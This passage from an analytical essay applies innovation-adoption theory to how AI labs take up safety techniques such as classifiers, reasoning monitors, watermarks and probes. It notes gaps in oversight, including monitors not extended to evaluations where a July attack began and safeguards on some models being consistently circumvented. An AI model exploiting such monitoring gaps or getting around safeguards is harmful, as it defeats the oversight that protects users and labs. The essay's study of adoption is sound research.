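Van de Ven objects to treating adoption as a linear sequence. He was criticizing Rogers's 1983 model, which runs from awareness of an innovation through a trial to use or rejection, but the objection also applies to the five organizational stages. In his hospital cases, shocks triggered action, and the work split into parallel paths soon after the decision to adopt because one new procedure required new roles and new administrative rules. Setbacks then forced people to go back and reinvent parts of the innovation. He also cites research in which the stages of adoption were less orderly for technically complex innovations than for simple ones, which is a problem for applying the stages to AI.

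Several of the AI cases show this disorder:

- OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and its computing power before the team had a technique to adopt, so the commitment came before matching.
- Anthropic put its classifiers into use in May 2025 and returned to redefining them within a year. It then had to decide their scope again for Fable 5.
- OpenAI withdrew a long-running model from its staff, rebuilt the monitoring, restored access, and rebuilt the monitoring again after the July incident.
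- Google DeepMind's probes began as the baseline in a test of another technique.
- Inoculation prompting shows no separate redefining stage, because researchers changed little besides the wording of prompts.
- Anthropic's pledge to pause went from written policy to withdrawal.

Meyer and Goes, who used a stage model themselves, thought the evidence for such models was meager. They expected stage models to fit equipment better than adaptable processes, and to fit organizations with a fixed decision procedure better than those that decide by intuition. A watermark or a classifier resembles equipment because a company either runs it or doesn't. A ban on grading a model's reasoning is closer to a process because its meaning depends on how dozens of engineers apply it, and it is the hardest case in which to tell where adopting ends and clarifying begins.

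Defenders can reply that the stages still work as a checklist. Whatever the order, a company has to know which problem it is solving, whether the technique fits, what has to change, who must do what, and what will keep the practice going. The cases give this reply some support. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning, and the failure occurred there. OpenAI had not extended its monitors to evaluations, where the July attack began.

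A checklist this general can fit any failure after the event, which weakens the reply. A fairer test would be to mark the unanswered questions for a technique that a lab is adopting now and see whether trouble appears there. Two people would have to mark the questions separately to see whether they agree on which are open. If they often disagreed, the stages would be too vague even to use as a checklist.

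### What stays out of sight

Labs choose which of their safety work to publish. The post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from people at the three companies, though parts of it are, by its own description, speculative. Calvin French-Owen, in an essay about his time at OpenAI, said that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, but that his own freedom might not be typical. Steven Adler, who had left the company, reported pushback on several projects.

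Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report that the post summarizes. Two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish, limited mainly by the effort it takes and sometimes by commercial or safety concerns.

Many of the reasons for not publishing are harmless. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth the time. Other reasons would distort the table. A lab that publishes a technique it considers too expensive to use invites criticism for not using it. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

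These reasons bias the evidence in opposite directions. If labs don't disclose costly techniques, more techniques stall at matching than the table suggests, and if they don't disclose engineering work, more become routine. The table probably misses cases of both kinds, and nobody outside the labs knows which kind is more common.

Outsiders often reveal the failures that embarrass a company. Journalists revealed the unused watermark, the Superalignment team's missing computing power and OpenAI's rushed tests. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI knew its cause. But Google DeepMind published its own negative results on autoencoders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that graders had seen their models' reasoning. The autoencoder result was easy to admit because the team presented a better method in the same post. The grading problems were harder to admit, and the reports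 on them are among the best evidence in the table.

Leaks also affect the comparison between companies. OpenAI appears in five of the eight cases, and former employees and reporters supplied much of the evidence in three of them. Its longer list of stalls may mean that it adopts safety techniques less readily, or that more people have talked about it.

Some adopted techniques may have failed without anyone outside the labs noticing. Klein and Knight report estimates that nearly half or more of all attempts to implement major technological and administrative changes fail. The labs adopted eight of the techniques in the table, and only one, the capability tests with Anthropic's pledge, has visibly lost a part. If each technique independently had an even chance of failing, the probability of at most one failure would be 9/256, or about 3.5%. The low count could also mean that labs are unusually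 good at implementation because they develop their own techniques, or that the estimates are too high for changes of this kind.

### Weak techniques, cost and competition

The stages describe where a technique stopped but do not explain why, and any explanation based on how organizations behave competes with three simpler ones.

The first explanation is that the technique was not good enough. This explains the rejection of autoencoders. It may also explain why weak-to-strong training stalled, since the method is meant for supervising systems smarter than people and a product team had no immediate use for it. It does not explain the watermark, which OpenAI eventually launched with its main weaknesses unsolved.

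The computing power a technique needs explains more. Google and Anthropic quickly adopted probes and inoculation prompting, which take almost no extra computing power. Anthropic could run its classifiers more widely once they needed little of it. This agrees with Meyer and Goes, who found that a technology's features mattered most. But OpenAI delayed its watermark even though it took little computing power to run, and made its monitors compulsory within weeks even though they took a lot.

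Competition is the best explanation for the watermark and for Anthropic's withdrawn pledge, and the companies' own statements support it in both cases. It also helps explain OpenAI's short testing periods, but it fits badly with the company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Hugging Face incident, a shock in Van de Ven's sense, explains the growth of monitoring after July 2026 better than quality, cost or competition does. Between June and August, the monitors did not suddenly become much better or cheaper, and OpenAI's rivals did not force it to act.

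A law can remove the competitive obstacle, but a company may then do only what the law requires. Van de Ven cites a study of 28 American nuclear power companies after regulators imposed new safety procedures. Plants with poor safety records tended to follow the rules to the letter, and their performance stayed poor. Those with good records adapted the rules to their own circumstances and continued to do well. OpenAI's decision to turn on its watermark by default only in the European Union looks more like following the rules to the letter, though the rollout is too recent to judge.

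Many experts think adoption is often the obstacle. In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write, "Many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". They add that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Hugging Face incident fits the claim, since OpenAI already had a monitor it could have used.

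The statement is a shared judgment, and the executive summary that contains it does not show how existing methods would have stopped individual incidents. In protecting children from abusive images, Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature and see standardization and adoption as the main obstacles, including for watermarks and detection tools. For biological and chemical misuse, they report that people can consistently get around the safeguards on some models. They call for research on how to verify that supervision of AI systems by other AI systems works.
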